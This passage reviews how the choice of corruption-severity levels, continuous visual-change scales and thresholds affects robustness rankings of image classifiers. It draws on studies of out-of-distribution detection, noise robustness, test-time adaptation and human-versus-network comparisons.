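The best large-scale evidence comes from a different task, detecting images of classes that a classifier was not trained on. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) tested classifiers on this task in *A Framework for Benchmarking Class-Out-of-Distribution Detection and Its Application to ImageNet*. A classifier trained on monarch butterflies but not viceroys should be less confident when given an image of a viceroy. Its score is the probability that a random image from a known class gets higher confidence than a random image from an unknown one, so guessing scores 0.5.

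They tested 525 classifiers at levels 0 to 10 and built the levels separately for each classifier. They measured the classifier's average confidence on 150 pictures of each unknown class and sorted the classes by the result. Level 0 contains the 1,000 classes that made the classifier least confident, level 10 contains the 1,000 that made it most confident, and the other levels are evenly spaced between them. They used 50 other pictures per class for the test.

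Galil and colleagues then ranked the classifiers at each level and correlated the rankings. The last column below gives a rough estimate of the share of classifier pairs that change order, calculated from each correlation by assuming normally distributed scores.

| Levels compared | Rank correlation | Pairs that change order |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 6 | 0.993 | 4% |
| 0 and 5 | 0.846 | 17% |
| 9 and 10 | 0.812 | 19% |
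| 5 and 10 | 0.576 | 30% |
| 0 and 10 | 0.376 | 37% |

They conclude that a few levels are usually enough for choosing the best model. This is reasonable for levels 1 to 8, where every correlation is at least 0.846, but less so for level 10, whose correlations with levels 0 to 8 are all 0.675 or lower. All the classifiers score close to chance at level 10, so small differences decide their ranks.

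Both cases in the proof occur in the results. A large vision transformer, ViT-L/32-384, had the best score at every level, so it would come first under any weighting of the levels. The best version of CLIP beat 96% of the other models on average but fell below the median at level 10. Among three ResNet-50 networks trained in different ways, the CLIP network led up to level 6 and trailed after that. Galil and colleagues suggest that CLIP, which matches pictures with text, confuses classes with similar names, and that such classes are more common at the higher levels.

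The ranking of training methods also changed with severity. Pretraining on a larger set of classes helped more than distillation, in which a network learns to imitate another, up to level 3, but distillation helped more at most of the higher levels.

Unlike a higher corruption level, a higher level here changes what the pictures show and leaves their quality the same. The levels are also tailored to each classifier, so two classifiers at level 5 see different sets of classes, whereas a corruption benchmark gives every model the same pictures. Galil and colleagues tailored them because an earlier test set, ImageNet-O, consisted of pictures chosen to fool a ResNet-50, which then ranked last of all 525 classifiers.

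They defend comparing classifiers at levels tailored to each one. Suppose classifier A scores higher on its own hardest classes than B does on B's hardest. A must do at least as well on B's hardest classes as on its own, so A beats B on B's hardest classes. A similar argument works for the easiest classes, but neither argument applies to the levels in between.

The high correlations are also less reassuring for methods that perform similarly. The 525 classifiers vary widely in quality, and a strong model is easy to rank above a weak one at any level. A related correlation in the same paper, between a classifier's accuracy and its detection score, was 0.60 to 0.73 for all the models at levels 0 to 8, but only 0.34 to 0.43 among the most accurate fifth. A new training method usually competes with others within a point or two of it, so its rank could be much less stable than the high correlations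 suggest.

### Ranks on clean and noisy pictures

In *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision*, Kim, Kawano and colleagues (2025) ranked 1,174 pretrained models from the open library timm by accuracy on clean ImageNet images, then ranked them again after adding Gaussian noise to the images. They treat a model that climbs in the ranking as robust. One small-input transformer climbed from 1,075th to 569th, while another transformer fell from 302nd to 657th.

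From these changes and from further experiments, they conclude that four design choices help against noise:

- larger patches or filters in the first layer
- smaller input pictures
- average pooling, which merges neighbouring values by averaging them, instead of keeping only the largest
- ordinary supervised training instead of CLIP training

The input size that gives higher accuracy can change between clean and noisy images. The paper lists 12 pairs of transformers that differ only in input image size. The version with the larger input is more accurate on clean images in all 12 pairs but less accurate on noisy ones in nine, although four of those nine gaps are under half a point. One of the larger gaps is for a version of ViT-B/16.

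| Input width | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with noise |
|---|---|---|
| 224 pixels | 81.79% | 60.91% |
| 384 pixels | 84.20% | 54.91% |

By the tie formula, the 384-pixel version is better only if more than 71% of the pictures are clean. Kim and colleagues attribute the effect to resizing, because a noisy picture shrunk to 224 pixels has about a third as much noise energy per pixel as the same picture shrunk to 384.

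For patch size, the change of rank is misleading. A patch is the square of pixels that a transformer treats as one unit. In all nine of the paper's comparisons between models that differ only in patch size, the model with smaller patches is more accurate on both clean and noisy pictures, so it ranks higher however the two are weighted. Kim and colleagues nevertheless recommend a ViT-B with 32-pixel patches as an example of robust design because it climbed 327 places. It gets 65.3% of noisy pictures right, while the version with 16-pixel patches gets 71.2% but climbed only 65 places. Their separate experiments with ResNet-50 are better evidence for larger filters, because accuracy on noisy pictures rose with filter size.

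A model near the bottom of the ranking can gain more places than one near the top, and the accuracy gap between ranks also varies. Around 300th place on clean images, models 45 places apart differ by a third of a percentage point. Near the bottom, models only 15 places apart differ by more than half a point. Accuracy under noise is therefore a better basis for choosing a model for noisy images than the number of places it gained.

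The CLIP result may come from normalisation. CLIP models divide colour values by about 0.27, while many supervised transformers divide by 0.5, so the same noise is almost twice as large in CLIP's input. The picture's contrast grows by the same factor, so the larger noise doesn't prove that normalisation is the cause. But when Kim and colleagues used the larger divisor to fine-tune a CLIP model on pet photographs, its accuracy under noise rose from 76.3% to 87.2%.

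### How researchers choose the levels

Researchers sometimes choose a level because of what it does to accuracy. *SwordBench*, which leaves out level 5, runs its noise tests at level 4. Its developers chose Gaussian and shot noise at that level because accuracy dropped consistently across the models. The tests measure how well a method can undo the effect of a corruption by editing the model's internal representation. The score is

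$$\frac{\text{clean accuracy} - \text{accuracy after editing}}{\text{clean accuracy} - \text{accuracy before editing}}$$

where both "editing" terms refer to corrupted pictures. At a mild level, the denominator would be close to zero and the ratio would swing wildly, so a level with a clear drop is a sensible choice. But a method that comes first at level 4 may not come first at level 2.

Cohen and Gilmore (2026) extend the schedule in *ConwayNet*, which tests a way of regulating a network's layers with rules based on Conway's Game of Life. They add four levels of noise to the five used in the common corruption benchmarks, continuing towards pure noise. They report the gain over levels 1 to 5 separately from the gain over levels 1 to 9, so readers can see whether the gain depends on where the schedule stops.

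Their method improves accuracy under noise but somewhat reduces clean accuracy. The accuracy curve of any method with this tradeoff must cross the baseline's somewhere between zero noise and the strengths at which the method is more accurate. If the lowest severity level tested is above the crossing, the results will not show it. In one experiment, Cohen and Gilmore avoid this problem by training both networks to the same clean accuracy. Tests that vary the noise strength continuously can locate the crossing.

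### Test-time adaptation by level

Some papers on test-time adaptation, in which a model adjusts itself to unlabelled test images, report results only at level 5, as *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* does. *FIND* (2026), which adapts detectors for laser-scanner data, also reports results at easy and moderate levels in an appendix. Its method has the best average at those levels too, so its lead doesn't depend on testing at the harshest level.

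Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026) give the clearest results by level in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*. They ran three methods on all 75 combinations of corruption and level in CIFAR-10-C, with 10,000 images per combination. All three methods work on batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal values using a mean and a variance stored during training.

- BN-Adapt replaces the stored mean and variance with those of the current batch of test pictures.
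- TENT does the same and also adjusts the scale and shift of each channel to make the network's predictions more confident.
- EATA works like TENT but skips pictures on which the network is unsure or that resemble earlier ones, and it limits how far the parameters can move.

The table gives average accuracy in per cent. The last column shows the number of corruptions, out of 15, on which TENT did worse than the unadapted network.

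| Level | Unadapted | BN-Adapt | TENT | TENT's gain (points) | Corruptions harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.90 | 90.37 | 90.87 | 3.97 | 4 |
| 2 | 81.34 | 88.33 | 89.12 | 7.78 | 1 |
| 3 | 74.92 | 86.50 | 87.55 | 12.63 | 1 |
| 4 | 67.64 | 83.38 | 84.79 | 17.15 | 0 |
| 5 | 56.49 | 79.56 | 81.42 | 24.93 | 0 |

TENT gains 13.3 points averaged over all five levels but 24.9 at level 5, so a paper that tested only level 5 would report nearly twice the average benefit. It would also miss all the harm, which occurs under brightness at levels 1 to 3 and under fog, contrast and defocus blur at level 1. BN-Adapt and EATA also do harm under fog at level 2. The CIFAR-10-C settings are very mild in these cases, and the unadapted network was already right at least 90% of the time.

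The losses are small. At level 1 of brightness, TENT lowers accuracy by 1.14 points, or 114 pictures in 10,000. Guha Majumdar and Saha suggest that TENT, which makes predictions more confident, can overshoot when they are already good. But BN-Adapt, which doesn't do this, lowers accuracy by 0.79 points in the same condition, so most of the harm probably comes from replacing the stored mean and variance. Estimates from a batch of 200 pictures are less precise than stored values from the whole training set, and replacing the stored values helps little when the pictures have barely changed. In a separate test at levels 3 and 5, BN-Adapt became more accurate with larger batches in every case, which is consistent with this explanation.

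Whether TENT beats no adaptation therefore depends on the level, but whether it beats EATA hardly does. TENT leads EATA by 1.04 points on average, and the average size of the gap, ignoring its direction, is 1.08 points. EATA's leads must therefore be rare or tiny, and they average only about 0.02 points over the 75 conditions. Guha Majumdar and Saha don't consider the ranking of the three methods established, because the methods' confidence intervals overlap. That is too cautious for these data, since all the methods were tested on the same images and can be compared condition by condition. The results still come from one network and one dataset, so the order could differ on others.

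### When training and test strengths overlap

Training on corrupted images also requires choosing how strong the training corruption should be. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, fine-tuned a ResNet-50 with Gaussian noise added to half of the training images and varied the noise's standard deviation. A standard deviation of about 0.5 worked best, well above the 0.38 used at level 5 of ImageNet-C. They also trained a version on ImageNet-C's own five standard deviations.

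The next table gives accuracy in per cent on all 15 ImageNet-C corruption types and on the 12 non-noise types. The last column gives the average accuracy on the three noise types, which follows from the other two figures.

| Training | All 15 types | Without noise types | Noise types only, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39.2 | 42.3 | 27 |
| Noise at the benchmark's five strengths | 49.2 | 45.2 | 65 |
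| Noise at 0.5 | 49.4 | 47.1 | 59 |
| Learned noise with local patterns | 50.4 | 47.0 | 64 |
| AugMix | 48.3 | 50.4 | 40 |

The two networks trained on Gaussian noise have almost the same overall score, but the one trained at the benchmark's five strengths scores about 6 points higher on the noise types and 2 points lower on everything else. Some of this difference may come from training at five strengths instead of one. Still, a network trained at exactly the tested strengths can score well without handling other corruptions much better.

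Whether training with noise at 0.5 beats AugMix depends on which corruption types are included. Noise training scores higher over all 15 types together, but AugMix scores 3.3 points higher when the noise types are left out. Rusak and colleagues put a score in brackets when the training overlapped with the test. They don't bracket the score for learned noise with local patterns, arguing that it differs enough from the test noise. But in the calculated column, that network gains about 37 points on the noise types and fewer than 5 on the rest, which suggests that the difference is too small.

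Rusak and colleagues also chose the noise strength of 0.5 by comparing accuracy on ImageNet-C, so the best value probably reflects that benchmark's severity settings. A lower value might do better on the much weaker noise of CIFAR-10-C. The strength used in training can also affect whether noise training seems to work at all. Rusak and colleagues note that an earlier study by Geirhos and colleagues found no benefit for unfamiliar corruptions, but had trained with far stronger noise.

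Researchers disagree about whether to train with one noise strength or several. *Diverse Gaussian Noise Consistency Regularization for Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (2021) draws the standard deviation at random from a range, on the grounds that a network can memorise a fixed strength and then handle other noise badly. Rusak and colleagues found that one well-chosen value was enough and that mixing several made the network worse on corruptions other than noise. The training methods differ, so both findings could be right. Results at each severity level would help settle this, since a network that had memorised one strength should do best near it.

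### Comparing scores from different papers

Two papers can test the same method correctly and still report scores that don't belong in one table. Some of these mismatches are repairable.

| What differs | Example | Whether a reader can correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | TENT gains 13.3 points over five levels and 24.9 at level 5 | Yes, if both papers give results by level |
| Dataset | Level 5 of Gaussian noise is 0.10 on CIFAR-10-C and 0.38 on ImageNet-C | No, because the pictures and classes differ too |
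| Schedule | One average covers the usual five noise levels and another covers nine | Yes, if the schedules share levels and both papers report them |
| Reference model | One paper divides by AlexNet's errors and another by a ResNet-50's | Yes, if both references have published errors on the same pictures |

The levels tested can differ between models even within a single paper. *Adapt for Planning, Not just Prediction* (2026) adapts world models, which predict how a scene will change so that a machine can plan its actions. For two of its models, the overall average covers four levels of each corruption, but for a third, DINO-WM, it covers only one, so its overall average is not directly comparable with theirs. The paper reports this difference and leaves DINO-WM out of its results by level.

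To change the reference model, a reader needs the corruption error for each type as well as the average. Multiplying it by the old reference's mean error A and dividing by the new one's gives

$$\text{CE}_{\text{new}} = \text{CE}_{\text{old}} \times \frac{A_{\text{old}}}{A_{\text{new}}}$$

for that type, and the average of these values is the new mean corruption error. The ratio of A values differs from type to type, so no single factor converts one mean corruption error directly into another.

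## Testing over a continuous range of visual change

A benchmark can draw a corruption's strength at random from the whole range of possible values instead of using preset levels. It can then measure how much each picture changed and plot accuracy against that change. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, built such a test for 14 corruptions and used it to compare 21 networks with 7,718 people. Their score no longer depends on a designer's choice of five strengths, but it still depends on how they measure change, because the measure determines how much each part of the range counts.

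### Measuring how much a picture changed

Parameter values are a poor scale for visual change because the same value can ruin a bright picture and barely harm a dark one. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) proposed measuring the change in the image itself with visual information fidelity (VIF), an image quality metric that estimates how much of the original picture's information a person could still get from the degraded one.

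VIF breaks both pictures down into wavelet coefficients, which give the strength of coarse and fine patterns at each place. It models the corruption as a loss of contrast plus random noise, and it models the viewer's visual system as a second source of noise. For a single coefficient, the score is

$$\text{VIF} = \frac{\log_2\!\left(1 + \dfrac{g^2 s^2}{\sigma_c^2 + \sigma_v^2}\right)}{\log_2\!\left(1 + \dfrac{s^2}{\sigma_v^2}\right)}$$

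Here s² is the variance of the original signal, g is the share of contrast that the corruption keeps, σ_c² is the variance of the noise it adds, and σ_v² is the variance of the viewer's noise. The numerator is the information that still reaches the viewer after the corruption, and the denominator is the information that reaches the viewer from the original. The full metric sums each over the whole picture before dividing.

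Visual change is the share of information lost:

$$\Delta_v = \max(0,\ 1 - \text{VIF})$$

Visual change runs from 0 (nothing lost) to 1 (everything lost). Shen and colleagues illustrate it with one photograph under increasing frost, with scores of 0.005, 0.71 and 0.96. Visual Information Fidelity (VIF) rises above 1 when a change makes the picture clearer, and the formula counts such changes as zero. The original version by Hu and colleagues also counted a change as zero if it was invisible according to a second metric.

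The next table gives the single-coefficient score for a signal with 100 times the variance of the viewer's noise.

| Change to the signal | VIF | Visual change |
|---|---|---|
| Added noise with a tenth of the signal's variance | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Added noise with the same variance as the signal | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| Half the contrast | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| Double the contrast | 1.30 | 0 |

Fairly light noise already uses up half the scale, so most of the noise that ruins a picture falls in the upper half.

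### From random strengths to a curve

For each corruption, the test of Shen and colleagues has six steps:

1. Pick a random picture and a random parameter value, with every value in the range equally likely.
2. Corrupt the picture and calculate its visual change.
3. Record whether the network classifies it correctly.
4. After 50,000 pictures, sort them into about 40 narrow bins of visual change and calculate the accuracy in each bin that has enough pictures.
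5. Fit a smooth curve through these accuracies that starts at the clean accuracy and never rises.
6. Take the area under the curve.

If a(v) is the fitted accuracy at visual change v, the score is

$$R_a = \int_0^1 a(v)\, dv$$

which is the network's average accuracy when every amount of visual change counts equally. Replacing "correct" with "the same answer as on the original picture" gives a second score, prediction consistency, which needs no correct labels.

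Sorting images by visual change also works for corruptions with several parameters, such as frost, because each image goes into the bin that matches how much it changed.

The way Shen and colleagues draw the parameter can affect the score by changing which pictures end up in each bin. They point out that all bins count equally, so the spread of pictures across bins won't affect the score once every part of the range has enough of them. That is nearly right, but the mix of pictures within a bin can also matter. Suppose a smooth picture falls in the bin around 0.5 when the noise's standard deviation is between 0.10 and 0.12, while a heavily textured one falls in it between 0.20 and 0.26. If every value is equally likely, the textured picture lands in that bin three times as often as the smooth one. If the values are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, it lands there only 1.4 times as often.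 If textured pictures are harder to recognise, the bin's accuracy depends on how the values are drawn.

The curve is never allowed to rise. This smooths out chance reversals, which is useful with small samples, but it would also hide a real reversal.

### How much of the range ImageNet-C covers

Shen and colleagues compared the coverage of their test sets with that of ImageNet-C on nine shared corruptions. They counted a bin as covered if it contained at least 20 pictures.

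| Corruption | ImageNet-C | New test set |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 59.0% | 100% |
| Gaussian blur | 56.4% | 97.4% |
| Defocus blur | 53.8% | 92.3% |
| Shot noise | 46.2% | 59.0% |
| Frost | 43.6% | 100% |
| Gaussian noise | 43.6% | 87.2% |
| Impulse noise | 38.5% | 64.1% |
| Motion blur | 33.3% | 97.4% |
| Glass blur | 33.3% | 94.9% |

ImageNet-C has 250,000 pictures per corruption and the new test sets have 50,000. More pictures make it easier to reach 20 in a bin, so the difference in coverage comes from the choice of strengths, not the amount of data.

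The gaps are in different places for different corruptions. For defocus blur, ImageNet-C has no pictures with a visual change below 0.2 or above 0.8. For Gaussian noise, it has almost none below 0.5, because its mildest setting is fairly strong.

The new sets also have gaps. Coverage is only 59% for shot noise and 64% for impulse noise, because evenly drawn parameter values rarely produce a small change. In those gaps, the fitted curve joins the clean accuracy to the accuracy in the first bin with enough pictures. This is a reasonable guess, since accuracy has to start at the clean value, but the test hasn't measured accuracy there.

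### Rankings that change with coverage

Under Gaussian noise, two pairs of models compare differently on ImageNet-C and the continuous test. SIN, the ResNet-50 trained on pictures with altered artistic style, is more accurate than the related network SIN_IN_IN on ImageNet-C but scores lower on the continuous test. Two versions of NoisyMix, a training method that adds noise, are almost tied on ImageNet-C, but the newer one scores higher on the continuous test.

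Shen and colleagues attribute both differences to the missing half of the range and call the ImageNet-C result biased. The explanation fits SIN well, since its clean accuracy is well below an ordinary ResNet-50's, and SIN_IN_IN had further training on ordinary pictures. A network's accuracy at small visual changes is close to its clean accuracy, and the continuous test gives half its weight to changes below 0.5. SIN can therefore be more accurate in heavy noise and still have the lower average.

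JPEG compression in the stored ImageNet-C files is another possible cause for NoisyMix, since it can badly hurt networks trained with noise. If the new pictures lack this compression, some of the difference between the two versions could come from the file format. Scoring both networks on new pictures with a visual change above 0.5 would separate the two explanations.

"Biased" is also a strong word for a test that covers a different range. ImageNet-C's weights may be better for a camera that takes only very noisy pictures.

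A more accurate model can also be less consistent. DeiT-B, a vision transformer, is more accurate under Gaussian noise than a large ConvNeXt trained to resist adversarial attacks, but its predictions change more often.

### Comparing networks with people

To get a human curve for each corruption, Shen and colleagues recruited participants on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each person saw a picture for 200 milliseconds, then a mask of random noise, and then chose one of 16 categories such as dog, car or chair. The short exposure limits the brain to a quick first pass, which is closer to how most networks process images. The 7,718 people who passed the qualification tests and attention checks gave about 70,000 answers on corrupted pictures and 50,000 on originals.

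The procedure follows *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018), which collected 82,880 answers, mostly from five or six people per experiment, in a laboratory with controlled screen, lighting and viewing distance. The online study gives a better estimate of how the average person performs, but each participant answered only about nine corrupted pictures, on whatever screen they had. It also has only about 5,000 answers on corrupted pictures per corruption, or roughly 130 per bin. At 80% accuracy, the standard error for each bin is about 3.5 percentage points, so the human curves rely heavily on smoothing.

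Two measures compare a network's curve m(v) with the human curve h(v). The first, the Human-Relative Model Robustness Index (HMRI), gives the share of the area under the human curve that the network also reaches:

$$\text{HMRI} = 1 - \frac{\int_0^1 \max(0,\ h - m)\, dv}{\int_0^1 h\, dv}$$

The second, the Model Robustness Superiority Index (MRSI), gives the share of the network's own area that lies above the human curve:

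$$\text{MRSI} = \frac{\int_0^1 \max(0,\ m - h)\, dv}{\int_0^1 m\, dv}$$

Suppose people average 80% over the range and a network averages 70%. The area between the two curves is 0.12 where people do better and 0.02 where the network does better. The network's HMRI is then 1 − 0.12/0.80 = 0.85, and its MRSI is 0.02/0.70 ≈ 0.03. A single ratio of the two averages would not show that the network does better over part of the range.

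Under Gaussian noise, no network reached an HMRI of 1 for accuracy. The three best networks were DeiT-B, the adversarially trained ConvNeXt and DINOv2 (a large transformer trained without labels). They beat people only where visual change was above 0.85.

Under uniform noise, the transformer DeiT-B is more accurate than the smaller transformer DeiT-S up to a visual change of about 0.8, then drops well below it. DeiT-B therefore has the higher HMRI, but DeiT-S has the higher MRSI. Which network is better depends on how much weight visual changes above about 0.8 get.

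On prediction consistency, the same three networks matched or beat people over the whole range of Gaussian noise. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a network always gives the same answer for the same picture, so its consistency starts at 100%. No participant saw the same picture twice, so human consistency has to be calculated by comparing different people's answers, which counts disagreements between people as inconsistency.

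Shen and colleagues also fine-tuned two networks on about 12,000 training pictures with continuous corruption. The table gives average accuracy over the range, in per cent. The human averages can be calculated from the published scores, because the area shared by the two curves equals HMRI times the human area and also (1 − MRSI) times the network's area.

| Corruption | People, calculated | Ordinary ResNet-50 | After fine-tuning | SIN | After fine-tuning |
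|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median blur | 84 | 53.2 | 69.4 | 52.2 | 65.0 |
| Frost | 81 | 42.9 | 57.5 | 42.3 | 51.7 |
| Glass blur | 82 | 46.8 | 64.7 | 33.4 | 57.2 |

The ordinary ResNet-50 starts 31 to 38 points behind people, and fine-tuning closes roughly half the gap. But training on a corruption usually helps with that corruption, so the gain doesn't show that continuous strengths are better to train on than preset ones. Fine-tuning on an equal number of pictures at the five ImageNet-C levels would test that. The gain also may not carry over to other corruptions. Geirhos and colleagues trained networks on eight kinds of distorted pictures. These networks were 11 to 14% accurate on a noise type left out of training, compared with 6% for guessing and above 70% for a network trained on that noise.

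### Whether visual change is a common scale

If visual change put corruptions on a common scale, two corruptions that changed an image equally would be equally hard. For people, this holds within families of similar corruptions. Shen and colleagues found no statistically significant difference among the human accuracy curves for Gaussian, shot, impulse and uniform noise, or among those for five blurs (Gaussian, defocus, glass, median and a plain blur). They suggest reusing one human curve for a whole family to save money. This is sensible for a rough comparison, but with so few answers per bin, the test could easily miss small differences.

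The human performance curves for noise, blur, motion blur, frost and brightness start to fall at different amounts of visual change and fall at different rates. A change of 0.8 can therefore be easy for people under one corruption and hard under a corruption from another family.

Networks differ from people even within the noise family. People find uniform and Gaussian noise equally hard, but above a visual change of 0.8, the most robust networks do better under uniform noise.

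VIF also suits only some corruptions. It assumes that the damage at each place is a loss of contrast plus noise, so it can't handle rotation, zooming or stretching. Like PSNR, it compares the two images position by position, so even a small shift would register as a large loss. Shen and colleagues therefore restrict the method to corruptions that change pixels in place. They considered neural-network metrics such as LPIPS, which may handle more types of corruption, but worried that the range of types depends unpredictably on the metrics' training data.

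### What the spacing of the axis decides

Counting every amount of visual change equally is itself a choice of weights. Shen and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest, for example, giving heavy snow more weight for a system that will work in the Arctic. The metric used to measure visual change also affects the weights. Under uniform noise, human accuracy begins to fall only at a visual change of about 0.8, so about four-fifths of the score comes from pictures that people have little trouble with. A metric that tracked human difficulty more closely would give those pictures a smaller part of the range.

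An invented example shows the effect. Suppose two networks have these accuracies at visual change v:

$$P(v) = 0.90 - 0.60\,v, \qquad Q(v) = 0.80 - 0.36\,v$$

P is better for small changes and Q for large ones. Another researcher could plot the same results against u = √v, which also runs from 0 to 1 but gives small changes more of the axis.

| | On the axis v | On the axis u | P | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
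| A mildly changed picture | 0.25 | 0.50 | 75.0% | 71.0% |
| A strongly changed picture | 0.64 | 0.80 | 51.6% | 57.0% |
| Area under the curve on v | | | 60% | 62% |
| Area under the curve on u | | | 70% | 68% |

No picture has changed and neither has any answer. P is still better on mildly changed pictures and Q on strongly changed ones. But Q has the larger area on the first axis and P on the second. In general,

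$$\int_0^1 a\, du = \int_0^1 a(v)\, \frac{du}{dv}\, dv$$

so re-spacing the axis is the same as giving each amount of change a new weight.

Switching to another quality metric can change the order of the pictures as well as their spacing along the axis. Becker and colleagues give measurements for a simulated camera fault in which the black level, the brightness that the camera treats as black, is wrong. By SSIM, the step from level 1 to level 2 is the smallest of the four and covers 17% of the distance from level 1 to level 5. By LPIPS, it is the largest, at 35%. By PSNR, the picture gets slightly better at that step (17.6 to 17.8 dB), so PSNR and SSIM put the two levels in opposite order. Pictures that share a bin under one metric may be in different bins under another, which could change the shape of the curves.

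### Reporting a threshold instead

A threshold is the corruption strength at which accuracy falls to a set value, such as 50%, and using one avoids the problem of how to space severity levels. In their 2017 comparison of people and networks, Geirhos and colleagues estimated thresholds by drawing a straight line between the accuracies at the two nearest tested strengths. They also looked for the widths of uniform noise at which networks and people were about equally accurate.

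| Accuracy | People | VGG-16 | GoogLeNet | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 46% | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| About 17% | 0.60 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

People tolerated more than three times as much noise as VGG-16 and about six times as much as AlexNet, with similar ratios at both accuracies. All three networks are long out of date, but expressing the result as a noise width is useful because it can be compared directly with the noise a camera produces.

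Re-spacing the axis moves every threshold but keeps their order. In the invented example, P falls to 70% accuracy at v = 0.33 and Q at v = 0.28. On the other axis, the thresholds are 0.58 and 0.53, so P still has the higher threshold.

Which network has the better threshold can depend on the target accuracy. P falls to 50% at v = 0.67 and Q at v = 0.83, so Q has the better threshold at 50%, but P has the better one at 70%. Some networks have no threshold for a high target. AlexNet got only 70.0% right in that experiment without any noise, so it has no threshold for the 80.5% that people reached. A single threshold also can't describe accuracy that falls, recovers and falls again.

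Publishing the whole curve lets readers pick their own threshold. Geirhos and colleagues did so in 2018 for people and three networks (ResNet-152, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet) under 12 kinds of distortion, most of them at seven or eight strengths. People were slightly more robust than the networks to low contrast, and the gap was larger for noise, blur and rotation. The physical scale is also imperfect, because pixel values can't go beyond black or white. Geirhos and colleagues lowered the contrast to 30% before adding noise, which keeps values within that range up to a noise width of 0.35. Clipping affects 17% of pixels at a width of 0.6 and 44% at 0.9, so doubling the width at the high end less than doubles the noise.

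Thresholds can also serve as safety requirements. Hu and colleagues had about 2,000 people look for cars in degraded pictures and estimated how much visual change people could tolerate. For frost, human accuracy held steady up to a change of 0.84, and consistency up to 0.91. A network meets their requirement if its accuracy doesn't drop within the first range and its consistency doesn't drop within the second. This is stricter than requiring a good average, because good results in heavy frost can't make up for failures in light frost.

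### Varying a generated scene

Noise and blur are easy to vary continuously, but a formula can't easily cover an object in more and more snow. Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, used an image generator for this. For each of 100 ImageNet classes and 14 changes (six kinds of weather or dust and eight artistic styles), they trained a small set of adjustments to the generator's weights. Adding those adjustments at scale s produces the change at strength s:

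$$\theta_s = \theta + s\,\theta_{\text{change}}$$

where θ stands for the generator's original weights. Starting from the same random seed and leaving the adjustments off for the first quarter of the generation steps keeps the layout of the scene largely the same while the snow builds up. The published set has 192,168 pictures at six scales from 0 to 2.5.

Averages over all 14 changes show rankings that depend on the scale (accuracy in per cent, rounded).

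| Network | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 93 | 93 | 92 | 89 | 85 | 79 |
| ResNet-50 | 91 | 90 | 89 | 85 | 80 | 72 |
| CLIP (ViT-B/16) | 87 | 88 | 88 | 87 | 86 | 81 |
| DINOv2-L | 92 | 92 | 92 | 91 | 89 | 86 |

CLIP is 6 points behind ConvNeXt-B at the first of the six scales and 2 points ahead at the last, although its average over all six is lower. Dünkel and colleagues found larger changes in ranking for single styles such as painting, and also for ImageNet-C's contrast corruption at seven levels. They recommend reporting accuracy at different scales instead of combining the results into a single score.

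They also report failure points. A picture's failure point is the smallest scale at which the network gets it wrong:

$$s^* = \min\{\,s : f(x_s) \neq y\,\}$$

A failure point is a threshold for a single picture, and the spread of failure points shows how suddenly a network fails. Failures accumulate gradually with snow, but with the cartoon style many pictures fail at the same scale, 1.5, perhaps because networks start to label them "comic book", which is an ImageNet class. A failure point doesn't record whether a network gets the picture right again at a higher scale.

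The scale s controls the generator but doesn't measure how much the picture changes. Raising it by 0.5 increased the measured amount of the intended change in only 73% of cases. People could clearly identify the change in 24% of pictures at scale 1 and 84% at scale 2.5, so the lower scales mostly test nearly unchanged pictures. The same scale can also produce different amounts of snow and fog.

In generated pictures, a strong change can also turn the object into something else. Dünkel and colleagues generated 420,000 pictures and kept 46% after automatic filtering. In a check of 300 of the remaining pictures, only 3 no longer showed the right object. But the filter also removes some difficult pictures that still show the right object, so the published accuracies may be somewhat too high.

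A comparison with real photographs leaves it unclear how realistic the scales are. A ResNet-50 trained on ten object classes was about 95% accurate on generated weather up to a scale of 1.5, after which its accuracy began to decline. On real photographs of snow, rain and fog, its accuracy was 62 to 70%. Dünkel and colleagues attribute the gap to other differences in the real photographs, such as lower quality and partly hidden objects. That is plausible, but images with generated weather could also be easier to classify than images with real weather.

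### Practice in 2026

Recent benchmarks still mostly use preset levels. The crowd-counting benchmark CrowdCC, from October 2026, has three levels per corruption. Hasan and Peng set its Gaussian noise to standard deviations of 0.010, 0.025 and 0.050. If these are on the usual 0-to-1 scale, all three are milder than ImageNet-C's level 1, the mildest it tests. Combining results from the two benchmarks wouldn't give one continuous curve, because their images and tasks differ.

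The taxonomy that Becker and colleagues published in May 2026 is a compromise between the two approaches. It keeps the preset levels but gives the average SSIM, PSNR and LPIPS for each one, and it describes how to extend these measurements to corruptions stronger than level 5. A researcher who already has results by level could use these averages to plot accuracy against measured change without rerunning the networks. The plot would have only five points per corruption, and each would be an average over images that may have changed by very different amounts.
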